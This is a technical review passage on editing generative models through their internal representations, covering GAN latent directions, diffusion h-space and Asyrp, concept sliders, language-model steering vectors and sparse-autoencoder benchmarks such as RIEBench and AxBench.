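Shen and colleagues measured how entangled two attributes are by the dot product of their directions, which is zero when the directions are perpendicular. In the Progressive GAN, the directions for age, gender and eyeglasses were not perpendicular. An edit that made a woman older also tended to make her look male, and adding glasses changed both age and gender. The three attributes were correlated to a similar degree in the training photographs, where older men were more likely to wear glasses. The entanglement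 therefore seems to come from what the GAN learned about its data, not from a fault in the search for directions.

To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of $n_1$ that lies along $n_2$:

$$n_{1 \perp 2} = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

Suppose the age direction is $(1, 0)$, the glasses direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and each score is the dot product of $z$ with the attribute's direction. One step along the glasses direction raises the glasses score by 1 and the age score by 0.6. Projecting out the age direction gives $(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$, which leaves the age score unchanged but raises the glasses score by only 0.64. Raising it by 1 takes a step of $(0, 1.25)$, which is 25% longer than the original. If the two directions had a dot product of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the step would have to be more than twice as long as the original.

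Longer steps are also risky because the generator has had almost no training on vectors far from a boundary. With 512 latent dimensions, fewer than one random vector in a million lies more than five units from a given boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved that far along the gender direction, the result no longer looked like the same person.

StyleGAN can also be edited in a second latent space. It first transforms $z$ into another vector, $w$, and feeds $w$ to every convolutional layer. Large steps in this $W$ space caused fewer unwanted changes than in the original space. For instance, a large pose edit altered skin colour in the original space but was more stable in $W$. Almost all the attribute directions in $W$ were already perpendicular, so projection had little to remove.

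Yet making a face older in $W$ could add glasses. Shen and colleagues suspect that their linear boundaries in $W$ were not accurate enough. In the original space, where the directions did overlap, projection removed the glasses from the same edit. A small overlap between directions is therefore weak evidence that an edit changes only the intended attribute, unless someone also checks the images.

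Shen and colleagues ran such a check by rescoring 2,000 faces after editing them. In the Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score considerably, but raising age barely changed the glasses score. The dot product can't show this difference because it is the same in either order.

### Principal components and single style channels

A classifier can find directions only for attributes that someone has labeled. GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) needs no labels. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) describes it as finding the principal components of many latent codes and applying them at suitable layers of the generator. The first principal component is the direction along which the codes vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying perpendicular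 to those before it. The method needs codes that the network has already transformed, because the Gaussian vector $z$ varies equally in every direction and its principal components would be useless. A person then has to look at the resulting images to name each component, which may not match a single attribute.

Applying a direction to only some layers can limit what an edit changes. When Shen and colleagues applied their pose direction to all 18 of StyleGAN's layers, the pose score rose by 0.51, and when they applied it to only the first two, it rose by 0.42. The smile direction raised the smile score by 0.50 when applied to all layers, but by only 0.02 in the first two and 0.32 in the next two. An editor can therefore change pose in the earliest layers with little effect on expression.

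StyleSpace, by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, edits single channels. At each layer, StyleGAN converts $w$ into one style value per channel, which controls how strongly that channel contributes. StyleSpace looks for individual values that each control one visible attribute. These edits resemble Bau and colleagues' unit edits, except that they turn a channel up or down across the whole image instead of setting it to zero or a constant at chosen positions.

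### Why diffusion models needed another space

Some diffusion samplers, such as DDIM, add no fresh noise during generation, so the starting noise $x_T$ fully determines the final image. The process also runs almost perfectly in reverse, which lets an editor recover the starting noise of a real photograph. Finding a GAN's latent vector for a photograph is harder, and the person in the reconstructed image often looks different.

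The starting noise is hard to edit, although it might seem to be the diffusion model's latent vector. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, it contains 196,608 numbers, compared with 512 in the GANs' latent vectors, and no layer has organised them by meaning. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) note that adjusting the starting noise to match a text description distorts the image or makes the wrong change. Haas and colleagues needed more than 200 labelled examples to find a usable smile direction in the starting noise, but only a few in the space that Kwon and colleagues proposed.

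The h-space of a diffusion model consists of the activations at the U-Net's deepest layer, the bottleneck, across all denoising steps. In the model that Haas and colleagues used, which was trained on CelebA face photographs, the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers at each of $T$ steps. With 1,000 steps, one image has nearly 33 million numbers in h-space. Because h-space is not compact, its advantage over the starting noise must come from how it represents content.

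The U-Net's skip connections carry other information around the bottleneck, so h-space does not determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated portraits without changing the starting noise, features such as gender switched but the backgrounds stayed the same.

### Asyrp and the asymmetric step

Kwon and colleagues' method, Asyrp, adds a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck during the early part of generation. The details depend on how DDIM uses the predicted noise $\epsilon$ to get from one noisy image to the next:

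$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t + D_t$$

$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 for a clean image towards 0 for pure noise. $P_t$ is the network's current estimate of the finished image, and $D_t$ adds back the amount of noise needed for the next step.

Suppose that an edit shifts the predicted noise by $\Delta\epsilon$. The estimate of the finished picture moves one way and the added noise moves the other, so the next image changes by

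$$\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

With $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.5$ and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.4995$, the two terms are 0.7071 and 0.7078, and only about a thousandth of the shift survives. Asyrp avoids this cancellation by using the edited prediction in $P_t$ and the original one in $D_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; P_t\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon(x_t)\big)$$

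The cost is that the network has to run twice at every edited step.

Haas and colleagues found that the asymmetry isn't essential. They put the edited prediction into both terms, which needs only one run per step, and got very similar pictures after adjusting the strength. This is compatible with the algebra, because a change that is tiny at one step can add up over a thousand steps if the shifts keep pointing the same way. Kwon and colleagues demonstrated the cancellation with random noise, which has no consistent direction. The cancellation is also weaker when the sampler takes fewer, larger steps. If $\bar\alpha$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5 in one step, nearly a tenth of the shift remains.

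To find $\Delta h_t$, Kwon and colleagues compare images and texts using CLIP. To add a smile, they use the texts "face" and "smiling face". The loss falls as the edit moves the image's CLIP representation in the same direction as the change from the first text to the second, and it rises with pixel differences from the original. They train a small network to compute $\Delta h_t$ from the current step and bottleneck activations, instead of optimising a separate vector for every step. Training uses 1,000 images and takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

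Timing matters because diffusion models settle the overall content early and the fine detail late. Counting down from step 1,000, the smile edit stops at step 513, while the edit that turns a photograph into a self-portrait by Frida Kahlo continues to step 321. Ordinary denoising follows, and from step 167 the sampler adds a little random noise at each step to sharpen detail. An edit that stops too early changes the picture too little, and one that runs too long degrades it.

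Kwon and colleagues also trained the edit at other layers of the U-Net. Edits at the first six layers had hardly any visible effect. Edits just before and after the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune, and edits at later layers caused severe artefacts.

### Linearity and consistency across steps

Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has the properties that make GAN latent spaces convenient. A $\Delta h_t$ found on one face has the same effect on other faces. Doubling the vector strengthens the change, and reversing the smile vector makes a smiling face look less happy, although training used only the positive direction. Adding the vectors for several attributes changes all those attributes at once. A random vector as large as the smile edit leaves the face realistic, while a comparable random change to the predicted noise badly distorts it.

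Most of these claims rest on example pictures from models that each generate one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches. A user study with 80 participants compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of choices for ordinary facial edits, 76.8% for churches and 63.1% for changes outside the training data, such as turning people into Pixar characters.

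A second test used a segmentation network to measure how well the regions of the picture stayed in place, and DiffusionCLIP did better on faces. It scored 91.4% to Asyrp's 89.0% for smiles, and 89.9% to 76.5% for the Pixar edit. Kwon and colleagues argue that Asyrp scores lower because it makes desirable changes to shape, whereas DiffusionCLIP mainly changes texture and colour. A smile does have to move the mouth, but the score doesn't distinguish movement the edit needs from movement it doesn't, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is damage.

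The smile vectors are only approximately consistent across steps. Kwon and colleagues averaged them over 20 images and then over all the edited steps. Adding this fixed vector at every step gave almost the same result as using the separate vectors, with slight differences in features such as hair. But the separate vectors drifted further from the average as generation went on, and the differences were more noticeable in edits outside the training data, which run for longer.

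### Labelled examples, principal components and Jacobians

Asyrp depends on CLIP to recognise the attribute. Haas and colleagues offer a simpler supervised method, which uses generated images with and without the attribute and subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

A classifier picks out the images with the highest and lowest scores for each attribute, and subtracting the low-scoring group's activations from the high-scoring group's gives a direction for that attribute. Researchers often make steering vectors for language models by the same subtraction. Haas and colleagues also ran DDIM backwards on real photographs of 100 people and obtained directions for expressions such as happiness and surprise.

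One unsupervised method computed principal components at every denoising step and joined the first components from all the steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length had little effect, and lengthening them degraded the image.

Principal components mostly capture broad differences between faces, so Haas and colleagues used another method for small, local changes such as closing the eyes. It starts from the Jacobian

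$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

which records how each number in the predicted noise responds to a small change in each bottleneck activation. The right singular vectors of $J_t$ with the largest singular values are the directions in h-space that change the prediction most. In the CelebA model, the full Jacobian would have more than six billion entries, so the method never stores it. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $J_t^\top J_t$, which makes the strongest direction dominate. To find changes in one area, such as the mouth, the editor masks the rest of the prediction before the calculation. The directions come from a single image, but they had similar effects on other faces.

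*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) also uses a Jacobian but edits the noisy image $x_t$ instead of the bottleneck. The Jacobian measures how the bottleneck activations, summed over the grid to keep the calculation manageable, respond to changes in $x_t$. Its leading singular vectors give the changes to $x_t$ that have the largest effect on the bottleneck. Because the space of noisy images is curved, a direction may stop suiting an image as it is edited, so the method adjusts the direction after each small move.

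Park and colleagues found that the leading directions for different images were similar at the first denoising step, so they averaged them into directions that apply to any image. Averaging became harder at later steps, where each image had many directions of similar strength instead of a few dominant ones. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that the vectors become less consistent as generation continues.

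Both Jacobian methods search for changes with large effects, but a single change may affect several attributes. As with GANSpace, a person has to look at the images and decide what each direction does.

### Measuring disentanglement in h-space

Haas and colleagues tested the supervised directions on generated faces, before and after applying the kind of projection Shen and colleagues used. They edited 100 random faces for each attribute, repeated the experiment ten times, and used CLIP to score the change in all five attributes. The table uses their results to show each edit's effect on its own attribute and its largest effect on any other attribute.

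| Edit | Intended effect, original direction | Largest side effect, original | Intended effect, after projection | Largest side effect, after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

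The original directions were badly entangled. The glasses edit changed the age score more than twice as much as the glasses score, and the smile and hat edits had their largest effects on gender. Four of the five edits, including the gender edit, changed the gender score by 0.66. Each may have pushed almost every face to one gender, in which case the test could not measure any further change.

Projection helped a great deal, though unevenly, and afterwards every edit affected its own attribute most. The glasses edit's effect on age fell from 0.68 to 0.13, but its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, nearly as large as its effect on glasses. The age edit changed the glasses score by 0.40 before projection and 0.38 after it. CLIP may account for part of these measured side effects, since a model trained on captioned photographs could associate glasses with age and so give a different age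 score to a face that had only gained glasses.

The test also covers only five attributes and would miss a change in skin colour, hair or background, so the projected directions may be less specific than they appear in the table. Their entanglement before projection is still hard to reconcile with the idea that image generators keep attributes neatly separated.

### Models trained on more varied images

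Most of the clearest directions come from face models, whose training photographs are cropped and aligned so that eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place. When Haas and colleagues repeated their unsupervised methods on diffusion models trained on churches and bedrooms, the directions still changed the pictures, but the changes were harder to interpret. Like a face model, each of these models produces only one kind of image, so variety of subject can't fully explain the difference. Buildings and furniture vary more in position and shape than the parts of an aligned face, and a direction that applies the same change at fixed grid positions may work less well on them.

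Kwon and colleagues also tried Asyrp on a model trained on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object. They could edit its images, but h-space wasn't neatly divided by class. A single orange, a group of oranges and a sliced orange had different representations, so they had to collect similar images before they could train a direction. They acknowledge that Asyrp usually changes the main object and seldom affects the overall style or objects near the edge of the image. This limit prevents some edits and may make others look specific.

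*SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) extended the approach to text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The researchers record the bottleneck activations that a prompt produces and use the prompt as the label, so they need neither a trained classifier nor a person to name the direction. Activations from ordinary generation were noisy and changed too much from step to step, so the researchers added a small set of trained weights that lets the model predict the finished image in one step, and recorded the activations from that step.

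They used these activations mainly to study the model's assumptions. For ten professions, they compared a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" with versions that specified a man or a woman:

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance and $h_f$, $h_m$ and $h_0$ are the activations for the female, male and neutral prompts. A positive value means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the value was almost zero for teachers, and 58.3% of the images from neutral prompts showed women. For pilots it was 0.047, and 1.7% showed women.

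The relationship was looser in between. Doctors had a slightly higher value than chefs, but 45% of the doctors were women, compared with 11.7% of the chefs. The wording also mattered, particularly in SDXL. Changing "a female doctor" to "a doctor who is a woman" gave results across professions that correlated at only 0.66 with the original ones, and using "Ms." and "Mr." lowered this to 0.50. First names also gave a weaker match, and Zeng and colleagues point out that names can suggest age or culture as well as gender. A direction made from names could therefore change those attributes too.

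To test whether the vectors also work as edits, Zeng and colleagues subtracted the activations for "a portrait of a man" from those for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference while generating pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist. The sample pictures changed as intended. Vectors for square plates and cooking pots also worked on pictures of food, separately and together. But they report no success rate for these edits and no measure of what else changed, so *SCALEX* provides better evidence that h-space contains information about a concept than that the vectors can change the concept reliably and without changing anything else.

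*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) uses h-space to guide images toward an artist's style, the kind of broad change that Kwon and colleagues found difficult. The paper reports that the activations for different artists form separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. This shows that the bottleneck distinguishes the artists, but moving a picture from one cluster to another could still change its subject. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Asyrp's three stages (editing, ordinary denoising and added noise) and aims to transfer disentangled controls into a diffusion model's features.

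### Diffusion transformers

Newer generators that replace the U-Net with a transformer have no h-space in this sense. Kwon and colleagues expected the U-Net's bottleneck to work for editing because it has the smallest grid, sits just before the network begins to enlarge the image again, and receives no direct shortcut from earlier layers. A standard diffusion transformer keeps the same number of image positions from block to block, and each block adds its output to a running state, so no single block is clearly where the image is most compressed.

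Directions may still exist in such a model, since an editor can add a vector to the activations of any block. But the editor has to choose which blocks, positions and denoising steps to edit, and also which stream if the generator has parallel text and image streams. Later blocks can use information that an edit at one block leaves unchanged, much as a U-Net's shortcuts carry information past the bottleneck. Zeng and colleagues list *SCALEX*'s dependence on a U-Net as a limitation and leave transformers to future work. A limited search found no study that repeats the tests of linearity, consistency across steps and disentanglement on a diffusion transformer, so the h-space results can't yet be extended to these newer models.

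## Adjustable controls: concept sliders, steering vectors and sparse features

An h-space direction depends on a U-Net's bottleneck, but an editor can also build an adjustable control into the model's weights. In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) trained a small weight change for one attribute, such as age. The user multiplies this change by an adjustable number, which can be negative. Users can scale steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features in language models in a similar way. How clean an edit looks depends on the scale, so a result at one setting is weak evidence about the method as a whole.

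### How a concept slider works

Concept sliders use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to fine-tune a large model by training only a small addition to its weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the edited matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. If the matrix is 1,280 by 1,280 and $r$ is 4, training adjusts 10,240 numbers instead of about 1.6 million. With $r = 1$, the product $BA$ is a rank-one update like ROME's, except that gradient descent finds both vectors. The strength $\alpha$ stays outside the training, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

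To train an age slider, the researchers need a target prompt $c_t$, such as "person", and two opposites, $c_+$ for "old person" and $c_-$ for "young person". They want the slider to make an image $X$ more likely if it looks old and less likely if it looks young:

$$P_{\theta^*}(X \mid c_t) \propto P_\theta(X \mid c_t)\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_+ \mid X)}{P_\theta(c_- \mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta^*$ is the model with the slider, and $\eta$ sets how strong the trained change should be. Bayes' rule turns $P(c_+ \mid X)$ into $P(X \mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$. The factor $P(X)$ cancels in the ratio, and $P(c_+)$ and $P(c_-)$ don't depend on the image. The gradient of the log probability therefore contains only terms that a diffusion model can estimate, because its noise prediction is proportional to that gradient. The training target becomes

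$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_t) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_+) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_-)\big]$$

The frozen original model makes the three predictions on the right. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the model with the slider makes the combined prediction from the prompt "person" alone. The bracket resembles classifier-free guidance, with "young person" in place of the empty prompt.

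One pair of prompts can give an entangled direction. If the model associates old age with men, the difference between "old person" and "young person" includes some maleness. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a set $\mathcal{P}$ of attributes to protect and use one pair of prompts for each:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_t) \leftarrow \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_t) + \eta \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, (c_+, p)) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, (c_-, p))\big]$$

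Suppose that "old person" shifts the prediction by 1 towards old and 0.4 towards male, and "young person" shifts it by the same amounts the other way. The difference is 2 units of age and 0.8 of maleness. If both prompts specify the same sex, as in "old woman" and "young woman" or "old man" and "young man", the sex should cancel and leave only the age. Like UCE's preserved list, this method protects only attributes that the editor names.

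The model runs the first denoising steps with $\alpha = 0$, so that the original weights set the layout, and applies the slider only in the remaining steps. Kwon and colleagues did the reverse with Asyrp, which edits only the early steps. Starting a slider late lets the user turn $\alpha$ up further before the layout changes, but it weakens the edit. In a test of different starting points over 2,500 images, an earlier start raised both the CLIP change and the LPIPS distance from the original picture. The best balance came from starting the slider between timesteps 850 and 750 of 1,000, counting down from pure noise.

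Pairs of pictures can replace the prompts. If $x^A$ and $x^B$ differ in one respect, such as the size of the eyes, training fits the model to $x^A$ with a negative slider and to $x^B$ with a positive one. Moving the trained slider enlarged the average eye area by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs, with an LPIPS score of 0.06. Two methods that teach the model a new concept from example pictures enlarged it by 97% and 81%, with LPIPS scores above 0.2. The researchers also made pairs by changing single style channels in StyleGAN, and used them to transfer controls for cheekbones or the distance between the eyes to Stable Diffusion XL. They give example pictures for these transfers.

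### What the original tests measured

Gandikota and colleagues compared text-based sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt and prompt composition. Prompt-to-Prompt changes the prompt but reuses attention patterns from the original picture. Prompt composition starts with the ordinary prompt and later adds guidance from a second one, such as "old person". Each cell below gives the increase in CLIP similarity to the requested change (higher is better), followed by LPIPS (lower is better).

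| Edit | Concept slider | Prompt-to-Prompt | Prompt composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 / 0.06 | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 |
| Hair | 5.59 / 0.10 | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 |
| Rusty | 7.60 / 0.09 | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 |

The sliders changed the pictures least in every row, although prompt composition changed them almost as little for the sky edit. Each figure comes from a single positive setting, so the table can't show whether the change is gradual.

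For age, the researchers also checked how often an edit changed a person's apparent race or gender. This happened in 10% of images with the slider, 33% with Prompt-to-Prompt and 38% with prompt composition. Removing the protected attributes from the slider's training raised its rate to 36%, so most of its advantage came from naming those attributes. Training full weight matrices instead of low-rank ones raised the rate only to 19%, but it increased LPIPS from 0.06 to 0.23, more than removing the protected attributes did. The low-rank limit seems to matter most for backgrounds and clothing, which the researchers had not listed as attributes to protect. Restricting the weight change had a similar benefit in Bau and colleagues' church generator.

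Two user studies tested sliders meant to repair pictures. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and in 22% of 150 made with a "fix hands" slider from the same prompts and starting noise. In the other study, raters judged the picture made with a general repair slider more realistic in 80.39% of comparisons, after the researchers had discarded answers whose written reasons were too vague. The Fréchet Inception Distance, contrary to the raters' judgements, improved when the slider moved towards more distortion. The score had matched raters' judgements when Bau and colleagues repaired GAN pictures by switching off units, so it isn't a dependable substitute for human raters.

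### Later comparisons

One later comparison supported the claim that sliders cause little unintended change, and another contradicted it. Each was run by a group testing its own method.

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) adjusts concepts without training a slider. At each late denoising step, it runs the original model once each with the neutral, positive and negative prompts, then combines the predictions using the formula that a trained slider learns to imitate. Generating an image takes 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but the method avoids 22 minutes of training per concept. The test used ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100 sliders per concept and seven settings per slider.

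The evaluation measures three properties. Range is the difference in CLIP similarity between the two ends of the slider, smoothness is the evenness of the steps in between, and preservation is the average LPIPS distance from the unedited picture, where lower is better. The prompt-based method reached a range of 2.85, against 2.54 for trained sliders, and a preservation score of 0.018, against 0.062. Trained sliders were very slightly smoother. The difference in range is small compared with the reported spreads of about 0.8 around each average, but the difference in preservation is substantial. This suggests that the useful direction was already available from the prompts and that storing it in weights is a convenience. A control computed from prompts is also closer to guidance than to an internal edit.

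*CASL* reports much poorer results for sliders on photographs of faces. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a face model's bottleneck activations, then learns which of the autoencoder's features produce a named attribute. Its measure, the editing precision ratio, divides the average change in a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change in its scores for other attributes. On 32 photographs per attribute, a single selected feature scored 4.47 for smiling, 1.82 for youth and 1.06 for a big nose, while concept sliders scored 0.95, 0.94 and 1.04. The scores vary widely (±2.3 for the smiling result), and the two methods score nearly the same on noses.

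The slider's youth edit in this comparison had an LPIPS score of 0.57, while Gandikota and colleagues reported 0.06 for age. Among other differences between the tests, *CASL* edits real photographs, which the model must first reconstruct, and reconstruction alone gives an LPIPS score of 0.17. For youth, reconstruction alone also has an editing precision ratio of 0.77, not far below the slider's 0.94, so by this measure the slider barely improved on making no edit. This is surprising because sliders worked in two other evaluations. The photographs or the set-up may have suited them badly.

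### Sliders in newer generators

Researchers first built concept sliders for U-Nets, as *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) notes, and later extended them to the transformer generator FLUX. A LoRA can be added to a transformer's matrices as easily as to a U-Net's, but the resulting slider may not work as well. *Measured Sliders* (2026) compares two FLUX sliders that differ only in their training. One was trained on opposing prompts and the other on measurements of the decoded picture, such as brightness or light direction. As the setting rose, the measured property changed steadily in one direction in 9.6% of the tests with the first slider and in 99.8% with the second.

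The slider trained on prompts hardly changed the measured property, so small fluctuations could easily break a steady trend. The comparison also concerns properties that a program can calculate and words describe loosely, so it doesn't show that an age slider would fail in FLUX. In addition, the measure used for training is close to the one used for scoring. But the comparison shows that a slider can be set to any value and still hardly change the picture.

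Other successors apply the control elsewhere. *SliderEdit++* (2026) describes methods that adjust the text embedding, train a LoRA to suppress an editing instruction, or change the velocity field, which guides newer generators from noise to a picture.

A slider's negative half also needs its own test. In Gandikota and colleagues' tests, concepts with ready opposites, such as expensive and cheap, changed about equally in both directions, while the glasses slider could change little in the negative direction. Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, trained LoRAs on about 320 pairs of interiors to switch lamps on and off, and needed a separate LoRA for each task. Switching a lamp on changes the appearance of things already visible, but switching one off can require the model to invent colours and details that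 the bright light had hidden.

### How a steering vector works

An editor can get the same kind of control over a language model by changing its activations. The editor writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question, and records the model's state at one layer for each text. The average difference between the paired states is the steering vector $v$. Haas and colleagues used the same calculation for faces in h-space. While the model writes, the editor adds $cv$ to the state $h$ at that layer. The multiplier $c$ sets the strength of the edit, as $\alpha$ does in a slider.

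The value of $c$ means little by itself, since a long vector and a small multiplier can make the same change as a short vector and a large one. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a language model between calm and stormy passages about the sea, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the state it changes:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert c\,v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

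A value of 0.1 then adds a vector one tenth as long as the state. The experiment covered eight values from 0.05 to 0.5 at 28 layers. The vector changed the weather most effectively at the middle layers and at moderate to high strengths, where the writing also became less coherent. Changing calm to storm was easier than the reverse, an asymmetry like the one Golenderov and colleagues found with lamps.

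### When steering fails or reverses

A steering vector can work on average but fail on many individual prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found substantial limitations even on prompts like those used to make the vector. How well steering worked depended on the input, and for some concepts a spurious bias explained much of this variation. For instance, if most of the positive examples answered "yes", the vector could partly be steering the model toward saying yes. Many vectors still worked when the prompts changed, but several failed under reasonable changes of wording.

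Steerability on a single input can be measured by applying the steering vector at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and recording the model's preference for the intended answer at each one. The steerability score is the slope of preference against multiplier. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer on that input. An average over inputs can hide such cases because strong successes outweigh them.

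*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found two statistically significant predictors of unreliable steering in the activations used to make the vector. The first is low directional agreement, measured by the average cosine similarity between the final vector and the difference between the positive and negative activations in each pair. If these differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. The second is poor separation between the positive and negative activations. The study also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts, since different wordings can produce different vectors for the same behaviour.

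Steering may not change the output even when the concept is well separated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured 24 pairs of opposing concepts and distinguished three situations. If a layer doesn't yet represent the concept, steering there can't work. If the layer represents the concept nonlinearly, the difference of averages points in a direction that the model's output matrix doesn't use, so adding it has no effect. Steering works when the concept lies along a direction that the output matrix already uses. The paper suggests that sparse features might make steering work in the second situation.

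Tests of image sliders rarely include a measure like steerability. An average CLIP gain over 2,500 pictures could hide a minority that moved the wrong way. The closest counterpart is the share of steady changes in *Measured Sliders*, which checks each picture across the whole range of settings. The two measures differ because a slider can fail that test by stalling, without reversing.

### Sparse features

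A steering vector mixes together everything that distinguishes the two sets of examples. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the parts. It rewrites an activation $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j(h)\, f_j$$

where each $f_j$ is a learned direction, called a feature, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the strengths $s_j$ are zero for any given input. The number of features $n$ is larger than the number of dimensions in $h$, which suits the superposition that Elhage and colleagues described. An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from them. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and keeps few features active, often by retaining only the $k$ largest strengths. An editor then strengthens or weakens one feature by adding a multiple of $f_j$.

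The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so someone must search afterwards for the feature that corresponds to an attribute. This search matters a great deal in the comparisons below.

### RIEBench

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one step. They chose the four transformer blocks that most affect the image and trained on the changes each block makes to the activations, using 1.5 million prompts. Each autoencoder learned 5,120 features. Features learned from one-step generation also worked in four-step generation and in the original Stable Diffusion XL.

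Because the features have positions, an editor can add one to part of a picture. Their benchmark, RIEBench, uses this to transfer visual features between two pictures:

1. The model draws two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny.
2. A segmentation model finds the pig and the bunny.
3. The program ranks features by how much more they contribute inside one mask than inside the other.
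4. It draws the second picture again, adding top-ranked features from the first and subtracting some of its own.

The researchers took prompts for nine kinds of edit from the PIE-Bench benchmark and checked the first 50 examples of each kind by hand. They kept only those where both pictures showed the relevant content and the masks fitted, which left 20 to 47 examples per kind and 296 in total.

One experiment compared sparse features with ordinary MLP neurons and with a simple form of steering that transfers the entire activation inside the mask. Each method was tested with different numbers of features or different strengths, and LPIPS distance from the original image was plotted against CLIP similarity to the edited prompt. A better method reaches a given CLIP similarity with less change to the image.

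Sparse features did best on eight of the nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. The neurons also covered a good range, and Surkov and colleagues call the simple steering "highly effective". Transferring more features at full strength brought the sparse edit closer to the result of simple steering, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The main advantage of sparse features is therefore that an editor can transfer only part of an activation.

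The test also makes editing easier for every method, because for each edit the program copies activations from a finished picture that shows the desired content and was generated from the same noise. An editor who wants to add a beard usually has no such picture.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) tests steering in language models and reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. The benchmark uses a language model to write responses to instructions. Some responses are ordinary, while others must include elements related to a given concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". The concept may therefore have nothing to do with the instruction, whereas the two prompts in RIEBench differ in one natural detail.

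Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled features with supervision, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA. They also found that successful steering may not require very sparse representations. The first finding suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how features were chosen and named, and that the features themselves were better than they had seemed. LoRA still ranks higher, however, and it needs no autoencoder.

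RIEBench and AxBench reach opposite results on sparse features, but they differ in feature selection and baselines, so the results don't establish that sparse features work better for images than for text. RIEBench selects features using an example of the wanted output, and AxBench's sparse features improved greatly once their selection was also supervised. *CASL* also needed supervision to link features to named attributes in images. RIEBench's simple steering baseline copies an activation for one particular picture, while a language-model steering vector is an average meant for any prompt.

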